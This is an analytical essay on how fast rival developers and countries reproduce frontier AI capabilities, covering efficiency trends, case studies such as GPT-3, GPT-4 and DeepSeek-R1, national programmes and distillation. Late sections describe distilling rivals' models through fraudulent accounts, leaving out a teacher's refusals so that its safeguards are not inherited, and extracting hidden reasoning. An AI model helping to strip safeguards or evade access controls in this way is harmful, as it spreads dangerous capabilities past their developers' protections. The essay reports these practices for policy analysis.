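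Their largest model had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and Epoch AI points out that the result extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. The direction of the result seems more trustworthy than the exact factors. The result also matters more for hobbyists than for a company like DeepSeek, which trains at a scale where most of these gains are available.

In Gundlach and colleagues' example, a series of ever larger Transformers of one modern type gains 63 percent a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with ordinary Transformers. Followers already use Transformers, so to match the leader with less compute, they need better methods than the leader used. A fast historical trend doesn't guarantee that anyone will find those methods.

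### The price of using a model

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of using an already trained model to reach a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The decline partly reflects cheaper chips and competition between sellers, and it is little help in predicting how soon a follower can train its own model.

Writers often confuse the cost of training a model with the cost of using one, partly because the numbers can look alike. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay, lists three estimates, two for training and one for use, that have costs halving every six to eight months. The essay argues that their agreement is a coincidence. The cost of use matters to a criminal who wants to run a published model, but a government asking whether a rival can build its own model needs to know the cost of training.

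### What sixteen times the compute is worth

The framework can be turned into a rough forecast of the lag. Suppose that a leader has R times as much compute as a follower, that both have the same methods, and that the compute needed for any fixed capability falls by a factor of a each year. If both budgets stay fixed, the follower arrives T years after the leader, where

a^T = R, so T = ln R ÷ ln a.

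If the United States has about sixteen times as much compute, the figure ChinaTalk uses, and training needs fall threefold a year, then T = ln 16 ÷ ln 3, or about 2.5 years. ChinaTalk estimates a lag of about six and a half months. For efficiency alone to produce that lag, training needs would have to fall about 170-fold a year, more than three times the top of Epoch AI's interval.

But budgets have grown. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. If the leader's and follower's budgets both grow at that rate, the ratio between the budgets stays at sixteen, but the follower reaches the leader's old budget much sooner. The formula becomes T = ln R ÷ ln(4.1a).

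| Yearly fall in training needs | Lag in months, fixed budgets | Lag in months, budgets growing 4.1-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 48 | 16 |
| 3-fold | 30 | 13 |
| 10-fold | 14 | 9 |
| 50-fold | 9 | 6 |

If the fall is threefold and budgets grow, the lag is 13 months, the same as the lead that ChinaTalk expects from sixteen times the compute. If the fall is tenfold, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the lag is nine months, still longer than most measured lags. These calculated lags may be too short. If efficiency gains depend on scale, some of the measured gain comes from the growth in compute, and the formula counts that growth twice.

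The sixteen is probably the weakest number in the calculation, because it compares countries, and no country puts all its chips into one training run. American companies divide their compute among several rival frontier models, experiments and customers. If a Chinese developer's largest run used a quarter of the compute of an American one, a threefold fall and growing budgets would give a lag of under seven months, even without copying. Efficiency alone can't explain how close the followers are, but efficiency combined with growing budgets and a concentrated effort might. The calculation doesn't measure how much the followers also benefited from the leader's work.

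### Reaching a level and being ahead

Whether the leader's advantage matters depends on the capability. Some are threshold capabilities, whose effects depend on reaching a fixed level. A model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon is dangerous even if a rival has a much better model. Tucker and colleagues give the more benign example of self-driving cars, which become a mass product only once they are good enough. Through the access effect, everyone who wants a threshold capability eventually gets it, unless something other than training cost prevents them. The leader gets it first and may be the only one to have it for a while.

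The value of a relative capability depends on being better than an opponent. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of share trading, where a tiny speed advantage can capture most of the profit, and court cases, where a lawyer has to beat the other side's argument. In such contests, a follower can improve every year and still keep losing to the leader.

Hacking belongs in both groups. An attacker who finds an unpatched flaw in a hospital's software needs only a model good enough to exploit it. But that model is no longer good enough if the hospital has already used a stronger one to find and fix the flaw. Pilz and colleagues therefore suggest that leaders use their better models for defence. They doubt this would work everywhere, because even a very good model for predicting proteins may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

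The claim that a capability will spread anyway is therefore strongest when it is about reaching a fixed level of performance. It is a weak reason to expect a leader to lose a contest, because the improvements that help followers also help the leader.

### Ceilings, unequal budgets and secrets

A leader cannot stay far ahead on a task that has a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, leaving little for extra compute to improve. Near the ceiling, the leader's performance effect fades while the access effect continues, so others catch up. The leader may still keep its customers, for instance by building the model into products they already use.

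Small gains can still matter a lot when accuracy is already near its maximum. If a job takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes 37 percent of jobs, and a model at 99.9 percent finishes 90 percent. Two models that score almost the same on a test of single steps can therefore differ widely on long tasks. Tucker and colleagues make a similar point about systems that use the output of other systems.

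Followers take longer to catch up when the leader's budget grows faster than theirs. Pilz and colleagues report that training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and that GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. If the leader's training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a follower's doubles, and the compute needed to train a given capability falls threefold, a follower that starts with a sixteenth of the leader's compute takes about 19 months to match today's best model. It matches the model the leader builds a year from now about 23 months after that model is built. At these rates, the follower eventually gains every capability, but the delay grows with each new one.

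Secret methods also lengthen the lag, because they make f_a higher for the leader than for everyone else. If the leader's unpublished methods were twice as efficient, a 16-fold gap in compute would become a 32-fold gap in practice. With fixed budgets and a threefold yearly fall, that adds seven to eight months.

OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues concluded that such advances now spread mainly when employees change jobs, when information leaks, or when someone else has the same idea. Anthropic has been just as guarded about the methods behind Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that model's unusually large jump in capability, quotes a passage that calls the details "research-sensitive". Outsiders can't tell how large these secret advantages are, because a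 better model could equally result from more compute.

### When AI speeds up AI research

In a 2023 footnote, Pilz and colleagues suggested that leaders might one day use their own models to improve chips and algorithms, and so extend their lead. By late 2026, at least one company had probably begun to do this.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI use, with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

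The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores. METR warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate real improvement. It also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Employees guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated these guesses as very weak evidence.

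Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing it would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is plausible, but without the evidence, outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant overall acceleration of its own AI research, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75 percent of the company's working code, but people still had to edit about 88 percent of changes. Argon was better than the trend predicted, which DeepMind put down to more investment and computing power.

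The two findings are less contradictory than they look. DeepMind's internal index, based on 92 tests, rose by 0.091 points a month before 1 April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month afterwards. The later rate was about 1.3 times the earlier one, which is at the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic, but the difference was not statistically significant. DeepMind may have had a modest speed-up that its data were too noisy to confirm, or it may have had no speed-up.

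The companies may also differ in how much their models help. The online essay *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Google gains less because its models are worse at coding and research. It also estimates that engineers who work 1.6 times as fast raise the overall pace of progress by only 15 to 20 percent, because engineering is only part of the work, experiments need compute as well as labour, and some progress comes simply from larger training runs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise reports that Claude can match skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much worse at choosing which goals to pursue.

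If a leader's research speeds up and a follower's doesn't, the usual way of measuring the lag will understate the change. Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a follower and suddenly doubles its pace. A year later, the follower has reached a level that the leader passed nine months before, so the measured lag is nine months. But the follower will need another 18 months to reach the leader's current level.

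Followers can also use AI in their research, but usually not the best AI. Anthropic's speed-up came from unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A developer that relies on published models works with weaker assistants. The lags measured in late 2026 differ too much to show whether this has widened the gap yet.

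How far such a lead could grow depends on what researchers call the returns to research. If doubling all the research effort ever spent on AI software multiplies the software's efficiency by 2^r, then r is the return. When r is above 1, AI systems that do the research can improve themselves faster and faster. According to Epoch AI's essay, published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1 and ignore how much past progress came from larger training runs. Its author thinks a shortage of compute would probably prevent runaway acceleration. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but was not confident of that. If compute is the limit, the developers with the most chips will gain the most from automated research.

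## Who has rebuilt frontier capabilities, and how independently

Since 2020, a few American and Chinese companies have repeatedly reproduced the capabilities of one another's best models, usually within about a year. Developers elsewhere have seldom come close. Even the companies that caught up had some help from the leader, if only the knowledge that the capability was possible.

### Four routes to the same capability

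In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from 2022, the researcher Ben Cottier distinguishes four ways for a model or method to reach a new developer:

- Open publication: the original developer releases the model, code or method, or allows someone else to.
- Replication: another developer trains a model with the same architecture from scratch and gets within 2 percent of the original's scores.
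- Incremental research: another developer makes a fairly small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better result.
- Multiple discovery: two developers have the same idea independently.

Cottier left out leaks and espionage, which did not seem to have mattered up to then.

Independent replication here means training one's own model without the leader's weights or outputs. It is broader than Cottier's "replication" because the architecture can differ. The degree of independence varies. A follower that never uses the leader's model may still copy the leader's published settings, hire its former staff or use the same free software. Another may know only from the news that an expensive experiment worked. Even that can help a lot, because the leader had to risk the money without knowing whether the experiment would work.

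### How others caught up with GPT-3

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. Cottier studied GPT-3 and eight other models to see how others caught up. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. It published nothing about Gopher until December 2021, so anyone relying on public announcements would have put the lag at 19 months.

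The first model about as good as GPT-3 that outsiders could download was Meta's OPT-175B, which came out 23 months after GPT-3. Meta deliberately copied GPT-3, and researchers had to apply for the weights. OPT-175B scored about 2 percent lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks, so it barely counts as a replication. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had also tried to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded by late 2022. Before OPT-175B, most models in GPT-3's class came from incremental research, and their developers did not make the weights widely available.

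Cottier estimates that compute for the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 (90 percent interval, $5 million to $33 million) and $1.7 million for OPT-175B ($1.5 million to $2.3 million). Newer Nvidia chips, which could be up to six times as efficient, probably explain much of the difference. Including failed runs and preliminary experiments, the totals were about $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT-175B.

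Compute was the main obstacle. In an average project it cost about 16 times as much as salaries and 31 times as much as collecting the raw training text. Expertise was the next biggest obstacle, though money could partly replace it. Cottier estimates that four people with two years' collective experience of training large language models could have replicated GPT-3 with a compute budget of about $10 million, because they could afford some failures. With $2 million, a team would have needed the talent and hardware of the top three to seven laboratories.

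Google and DeepMind already had the chips, engineers and data to build a model like GPT-3, but they had not realised how useful one would be, or how predictably language models improve as they grow. Cottier therefore thinks publicity about GPT-3 did the most to speed up the development of similar models, ahead of donated compute and free training software. Smaller developers depended more on donated compute and free software. For example, the cloud company CoreWeave gave EleutherAI free use of its chips. Both EleutherAI and Meta used training code that Nvidia had published.

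Publishing technical details helps replicators only modestly. Cottier estimates that publishing all of a model's hyperparameters (the settings a developer chooses before training) saves someone replicating it about 8 percent of the compute. The lack of published training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months but Meta by only two weeks.

Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and on how performance grows with scale, another developer would have made the same discoveries about six months later, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 18 months. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told Cottier that colleagues had begun scaling up language models soon after October 2019, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". A researcher elsewhere guessed that GPT-3 had led other laboratories to scale up language models about a year earlier than they otherwise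 would have.

If OpenAI's papers saved its rivals only one month, they hardly mattered, but if they saved 18 months, they were the main reason the rivals caught up so soon. The study therefore supports the premise that other developers will match the leader without its help, but does not settle how much longer they would take.

Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, partly to delay wide access to powerful models. Cottier thinks both delays significantly slowed the spread of these capabilities but does not estimate by how much.

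These are one researcher's estimates from a handful of cases, and many of them span a factor of ten. The biggest secret of 2020, OpenAI's finding that simply making language models larger works very well, was also unusually broad. Every well-funded developer now knows it, so a leader that keeps quiet today is protecting narrower secrets.

Cottier was 70 percent confident that the top developers would publish less, and they have. Of 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without their training code, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

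### Matching GPT-4

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, confirmed that the model was a Transformer trained to predict text and then refined with human feedback. OpenAI kept almost everything else secret, but it revealed that it had predicted some of GPT-4's results from training runs that used a thousandth of the compute or less. This was valuable information for a rival deciding whether to spend $100 million on a similar model.

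Nine months after GPT-4's release, Google announced Gemini Ultra and reported that it beat GPT-4 on most of the standard tests Google used. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in Arena's user votes in March 2024, a year after GPT-4's release. The first Chinese model to pass the original GPT-4 did so 14 months after that release. In July 2024, after 16 months, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which was about as good as GPT-4 and had downloadable weights.

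OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. Each of these lags is about seven months longer if measured from then, although the other developers also spent time testing their models before release.

The followers knew the basic recipe, because researchers had published most of it before OpenAI stopped sharing its methods. They had to work out for themselves how to choose the data, design a network of that size and keep thousands of chips working together for months. Leaks may have helped. In July 2023 the analysis firm SemiAnalysis published what it said were GPT-4's size and architecture, which OpenAI never confirmed. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, which gave them experience they couldn't have got from papers.

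SemiAnalysis also reported that GPT-4's training used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Google trained Gemini Ultra on chips of its own design, and Meta used up to 16,000 of Nvidia's newer H100s. Matching GPT-4 evidently did not require one particular chip, but the first companies to do so could all afford very large numbers of advanced chips.

### DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1

OpenAI disclosed the central idea of o1 when it released o1-preview in September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train the model to reason at length before answering. Its charts showed that the model's accuracy rose with more of this training and more time to think. OpenAI did not say what it had rewarded or which problems it had trained the model on, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users.

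DeepSeek had to find a set-up that worked. It started from V3, its own general-purpose model, and had it practise on problems with answers that a computer could check, mostly in mathematics and programming. For each problem, the model wrote a group of answers, and a program gave each answer a reward r, for example 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. DeepSeek then adjusted the model to make answers with a high advantage A more likely and answers with a low one less likely, where

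A = (r − the group's mean reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. When all 16 are right or all are wrong, the comparison provides no training signal. Comparing answers this way avoids training a second large model to judge them.

DeepSeek first tried this on V3 without showing it any worked examples. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6 to 71 percent, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages. DeepSeek then added some worked examples and further rounds of training to produce R1, which scored 79.8 percent, compared with 79.2 percent for the full version of o1.

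DeepSeek also described approaches that failed, including rewarding each step of the reasoning separately. These failures suggest that it did much of the work itself.

In Cottier's terms, R1 was somewhere between incremental research and multiple discovery. DeepSeek had published the group comparison in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. It previewed R1 about ten weeks after o1-preview, and Moonshot announced a similar reasoning model on the same day as R1. Two Chinese companies found similar methods within months, so the method was probably not very hard to find for a strong team that knew it existed. They might also have found it without o1, but nobody has a good estimate of how much later.

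According to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index*, R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025. By then, OpenAI had announced a stronger model, o3, but had not released it.

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which, if true, would make R1 less independent. Brookings accepts that Chinese developers distil American models on a large scale but argues that this does not fully explain their progress, because they also publish real innovations. For instance, DeepSeek developed a method called sparse attention that reduces the compute and memory a model needs. Z.ai has adopted this method, so Chinese developers are learning from one another as well as from American developers.

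DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules by slowing the connections between chips. R1 therefore did not show that China could do without American chips.

### What the $6 million paid for

Many news reports said that R1 had cost $6 million. The figure comes from DeepSeek's report on V3, the model underneath R1, and covers only V3's official training run. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

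2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million.

DeepSeek stated that this left out its earlier research and experiments. It later put the extra training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000.

For GPT-3 and OPT-175B, all the compute used in development cost about four times as much as the final training run. If the same was true of V3, the total would be about $20 million, excluding salaries. A newcomer would probably need to spend more. Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the generation used to train V3, worth about $1 billion. DeepSeek has not confirmed this, and it would have used the chips for many projects, so the $1 billion is not the cost of R1.

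$6 million is a reasonable estimate of the cost of repeating DeepSeek-V3's training with every setting already known. A country hoping to catch up would also have to pay for the experiments and the team.

### Where the models and the clusters are

Epoch AI keeps a list of notable models, chosen mainly for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or frequent citation. Among the 2025 entries, Stanford HAI counted 50 from the United States, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each.

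A model on this list was not necessarily at the frontier. The Korean company LG had four notable models in 2025, as many as DeepSeek. The count also includes some models twice, because it assigns a model to every country where one of its authors' institutions is based.

Computing power is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's performance in clusters of GPUs, the chips that most developers use for AI. China had 15 percent, and Germany, Japan and France had marginal shares. The data covered only 10 to 20 percent of global GPU cluster performance, although Epoch AI considered the distribution broadly representative. It has since stopped updating the data.

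Several later publications state that the United States and China hold 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI. One is *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS took the figure from Epoch AI's 2025 data, and others took it from CNAS, so these publications do not confirm one another.

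A chart by the writer Dror Poleg supports a similar conclusion, using Epoch AI's list of models instead. Poleg added up the models' estimated training compute and found that, by August 2026, the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it.

A cluster's location doesn't settle who uses it, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out, since developers can rent many clusters remotely.

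### France

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is the strongest European developer. In October 2026 it released Large 4, a trillion-parameter model that uses 49 billion parameters at a time. Mistral trained the model on its own infrastructure, according to CNA's *France's Mistral launches AI model it says outperforms some Chinese rivals*.

Mistral advertises Large 4 as the best open model built in the West (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). It claims that the model is well ahead of other American and European open models and competitive with the strongest in the world. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that Large 4 beat Chinese models "on certain aspects, including cyber", but did not name the models or tests.

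If Mistral's own claims about Large 4 are right, the model is a few months behind the closed frontier, about as far as the best Chinese open models. That would make France the clearest exception to the two-country pattern. However, two months before the launch, Mistral began selling access to Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which suggests that it did not yet have a comparable model of its own.

### South Korea

South Korea has made the most systematic attempt to catch up. In 2025, its government began a competition to build national models that perform at least 95 percent as well as the world's best. The government committed about 200 billion won ($136 million) to support five teams, The Korea Times (2025) reported.

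South Korea's sovereign AI project required teams to train their models from scratch. According to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea's sovereign AI project*, the science ministry dropped Naver, an early favourite, in January 2026 because it had fine-tuned existing foreign models (trained them a little further for a new purpose). Naver had used technology from Alibaba. Korea JoongAng Daily's *LG AI Research discloses details of K-Exaone* (2026) also mentions claims that Upstage's model resembled one from China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and that SK Telecom's configuration was similar to DeepSeek's.

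A model whose design resembles DeepSeek's was not necessarily built from DeepSeek's weights. DeepSeek publishes its designs, so another company can follow one and still do all the training itself, which would make its work partly independent.

SK Telecom trained its first model, the 519-billion-parameter A.X K1, for about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 of Nvidia's H200 chips. That comes to between 1.8 million and 2.7 million chip-hours, similar to V3's 2.8 million, though on a newer chip. SK Telecom's consortium reported that A.X K1 scored 89.8 on a mathematics test where a later version of V3 scored 88.4, according to Computer Weekly's *South Korea debuts foundation model in sovereign AI push*. This suggests that a determined company outside the two leading countries can match a good Chinese model from a few months earlier, at least on some public tests.

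The leading models had improved by then. In August 2026 the best Korean entry, Motif 3, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index. The ministry ranked it tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China, according to Lee's *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). The best American models scored 63, 62 and 61, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). Motif 3 therefore had about 75 percent of the leader's score, and the 95 percent target would have required almost 60. Like other percentage gaps, this one doesn't show how many months behind Motif 3 was.

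The ministry said the gap had narrowed since January, but thought it was still large enough to consider restructuring the whole programme. It then eliminated Motif, whose model the judges had rated lower for practical use.

Chips are an obvious limit. The government planned to increase its support from about 768 to 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in the second half of 2026. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that a single American cluster, Colossus 2, has about 550,000 current chips. SK Telecom also bought its own H200s, but even several thousand more chips would hardly change the comparison.

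Korea's national AI model project was in some doubt by September, although the science minister said it would continue (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reported that the government now plans to spend 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) on a separate frontier programme from March 2027, about 26 times the $136 million it committed in 2025. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, wants the government to define its goal first, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different".

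### The Emirates, Japan, India, Canada and Britain

The United Arab Emirates has far more money to spend. Woodward and Rogoyski, two researchers at the University of Surrey, cite reports that it has put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. The country has its own family of open models, Falcon, and plans a five-gigawatt data-centre campus. But the chips are American, and to get them the Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on working with China. A government-backed project also builds on Alibaba's Qwen, so even very large investment has not ended the country's reliance on foreign models.

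Japan and the Emirates together account for nearly two-thirds of the publicly disclosed government-backed investment in national AI projects, by CNAS's count. Some of this money has only been announced, and most such projects build infrastructure rather than models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe Japan's aim as a selective fallback, with domestic models and compute for particular needs. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an online essay, gives a more optimistic account of Japan's ambitions, listing it with India, Germany and South Korea among the countries building models from scratch "aimed at the frontier". Stanford's 2025 chart includes no Japanese models, but it shows only selected countries.

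India hosts 11 government-backed AI projects, more than any other country, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Two of them presented new models, Sarvam and Param2, at a summit in Delhi in February 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Sarvam's developers trained it on Indian languages and that India uses it in health and education. Serving languages that foreign developers have often neglected is a sensible aim for India, but it differs from matching the American frontier.

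Canada's best-known developer, Cohere, trains its own models, mostly for business customers. Its Command A, released in March 2025, has 111 billion parameters and can run on two data-centre chips. Stanford's count for that year includes only one Canadian entry, which is consistent with a country that has expertise but little presence at the frontier.

Britain is harder to classify. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and its staff there built the first model to beat GPT-3. Stanford's ranking of organisations lists DeepMind's work under Google. Britain has many people who know how to build a frontier model, but an American company controls the models and most of the compute these people use. If Google withdrew access, the experts would still be in Britain, but the British government would need billions of dollars' worth of chips for them to work on.

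### Adapting someone else's model

Most governments do not try to match the frontier. As of June 2026, CNAS counted 21 government-backed projects that train models from scratch, more than double the number at the end of 2024. They make up about 40 percent of all government-backed model projects. All of their models are far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

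Most of the other projects that disclose their methods fine-tune foreign open models. CNAS identified the starting model for 25 projects, 14 of which used Meta's Llama. Mistral and Google's Gemma were the next most common. Projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates use Alibaba's Qwen, though Chinese models were rarely used before 2025.

Some countries have both trained models from scratch and fine-tuned foreign ones. Singapore trained the first version of its SEA-LION model from scratch but based the second on Llama 3, according to Lawfare. Sweden also has national models of both kinds, while Taiwan built its model on Llama from the start. Fine-tuning costs far less than training from scratch and adds local languages or specialist knowledge, but most of the model's abilities still come from the foreign developer.

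A country's own model can be useful even if it is weaker than frontier models. Switzerland trained Apertus from scratch, and the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents. According to CNAS, the adapted model translated them better than Meta's Llama Scout.

### One strong rival, or everyone

The three OpenAI cases show how differently a capability can reach a strong rival and the public. Months are counted from OpenAI's publication or release.

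| OpenAI's model | A strong rival has a comparable model | Anyone can download a comparable model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 7 months (Gopher) | 23 months (OPT-175B, for approved researchers) |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 9 months (Gemini Ultra) | 16 months (Llama 3.1 405B) |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 4 months (DeepSeek-R1) | 4 months (DeepSeek-R1) |

Three cases are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that at least one well-funded rival can rebuild a new capability within a year, even when the leader withholds the details. In the case of o1, the public got a comparable model as soon as DeepSeek finished its own, because DeepSeek chose to publish the weights.

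There is much less evidence that countries other than the United States and China could build frontier models independently. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no other country is credibly on a path to doing so. They estimate that 100,000 chips, a typical frontier cluster in 2026, cost $3 billion to $5 billion, but they argue that a determined state can always build last year's model. After their paper appeared, Mistral released Large 4, which may be closer to the frontier than they expected any developer outside those two countries to get, though Mistral's own figures are weak evidence for that.

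The evidence that "others will build it anyway" is strong for one or two capable rivals but weak for dozens of countries. Most countries get near-frontier capabilities because a company elsewhere pays to develop a model and then releases the weights for free.

That company can change its mind. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* cites Meta's decision about its Muse Spark model and signals from Alibaba about Qwen as signs that the supply of open models may be tightening. Governments that have already downloaded a model could keep using it, but to get anything newer they would have to rent access from a foreign company or try to build their own.

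## Capabilities copied from the leader

A developer can copy a capability by distilling a stronger model, downloading one with open weights, or stealing a model or the methods behind it. Distillation still requires the developer to train its own model. A downloaded or stolen model is ready to use if the developer has the hardware to run it.

### How distillation works

The developer collects questions in the area where it wants its model to improve, such as programming problems. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers. It then throws out the bad answers, for instance by running the teacher's programs and keeping only those that work. It trains its own model, the student, on the remaining answers and their questions.

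The training works on tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. If the teacher answered question x with the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the developer adjusts the student to reduce

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. The more likely the student is to write the teacher's answer, the lower L is.

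In a richer version, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described in 2015, the student learns the probabilities that the teacher gave to all the possible next tokens. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal enough for this, so rivals have to make do with the text, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

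Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a small example of this copying in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model, giving them 10,750 training examples in two languages. They then further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on these, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times.

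### What a student learns

In its paper on R1, DeepSeek compared reinforcement learning with distillation on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. It trained one copy by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and that copy scored 47 percent on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest. It distilled R1 into another copy by training it on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, and that copy scored 72.6 percent. Distillation worked much better for a model of this size, but DeepSeek thought that going beyond the existing frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

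Imitation worked less well in an earlier experiment. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's, but the models improved little or not at all on tests of knowledge and programming. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style without most of its knowledge. Starting from a better base model helped more than adding examples.

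The two results are compatible. DeepSeek's student model was larger, and R1's answers included the reasoning that led to them, whereas ChatGPT's mostly did not. Distillation probably works best when the teacher's answers include its reasoning and the student already has most of the relevant knowledge. This is why American companies hide their models' full reasoning and rivals try to extract it.

Student models learn even more from guidance on their own attempts. In Alibaba's report on its Qwen3 models, a small model scored 55 percent on AIME 2024 after training on a teacher's written answers. Reinforcement learning raised this to about 68 percent. Having the teacher guide the student's own attempts instead raised it to 74 percent, with about a tenth of the computing time that reinforcement learning took. Alibaba could see the teacher's probabilities because it owned the teacher, but a company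 copying a rival's closed model cannot see them.

Lambert points out that copying is also limited because the best models now need a lot of reinforcement learning. Most of the cost of that training comes from generating the student model's own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace. Researchers have also seen students get worse after training on a particular teacher's answers, for reasons that are hard to predict.

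A distilled model can sometimes outperform the model it was distilled from. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, did better than Opus on a private test of finding and exploiting security flaws, according to *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*. The test had only ten targets, but the result casts some doubt on the statement in an April 2026 White House memorandum that distilled products "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks".

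A student model doesn't necessarily inherit its teacher's safeguards, because the student's developer chooses which of the teacher's answers to keep and can leave out refusals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also reports that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities from exchanges that contain little about either subject. The report gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because better general reasoning helps with most tasks.

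### How much Chinese developers have copied

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

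Lambert thought DeepSeek's share was too small to matter. But if each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax together would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. By comparison, developers used about 20 billion tokens of example answers to train Olmo 3, an open American model.

The volumes in Anthropic's September report were much larger:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
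|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

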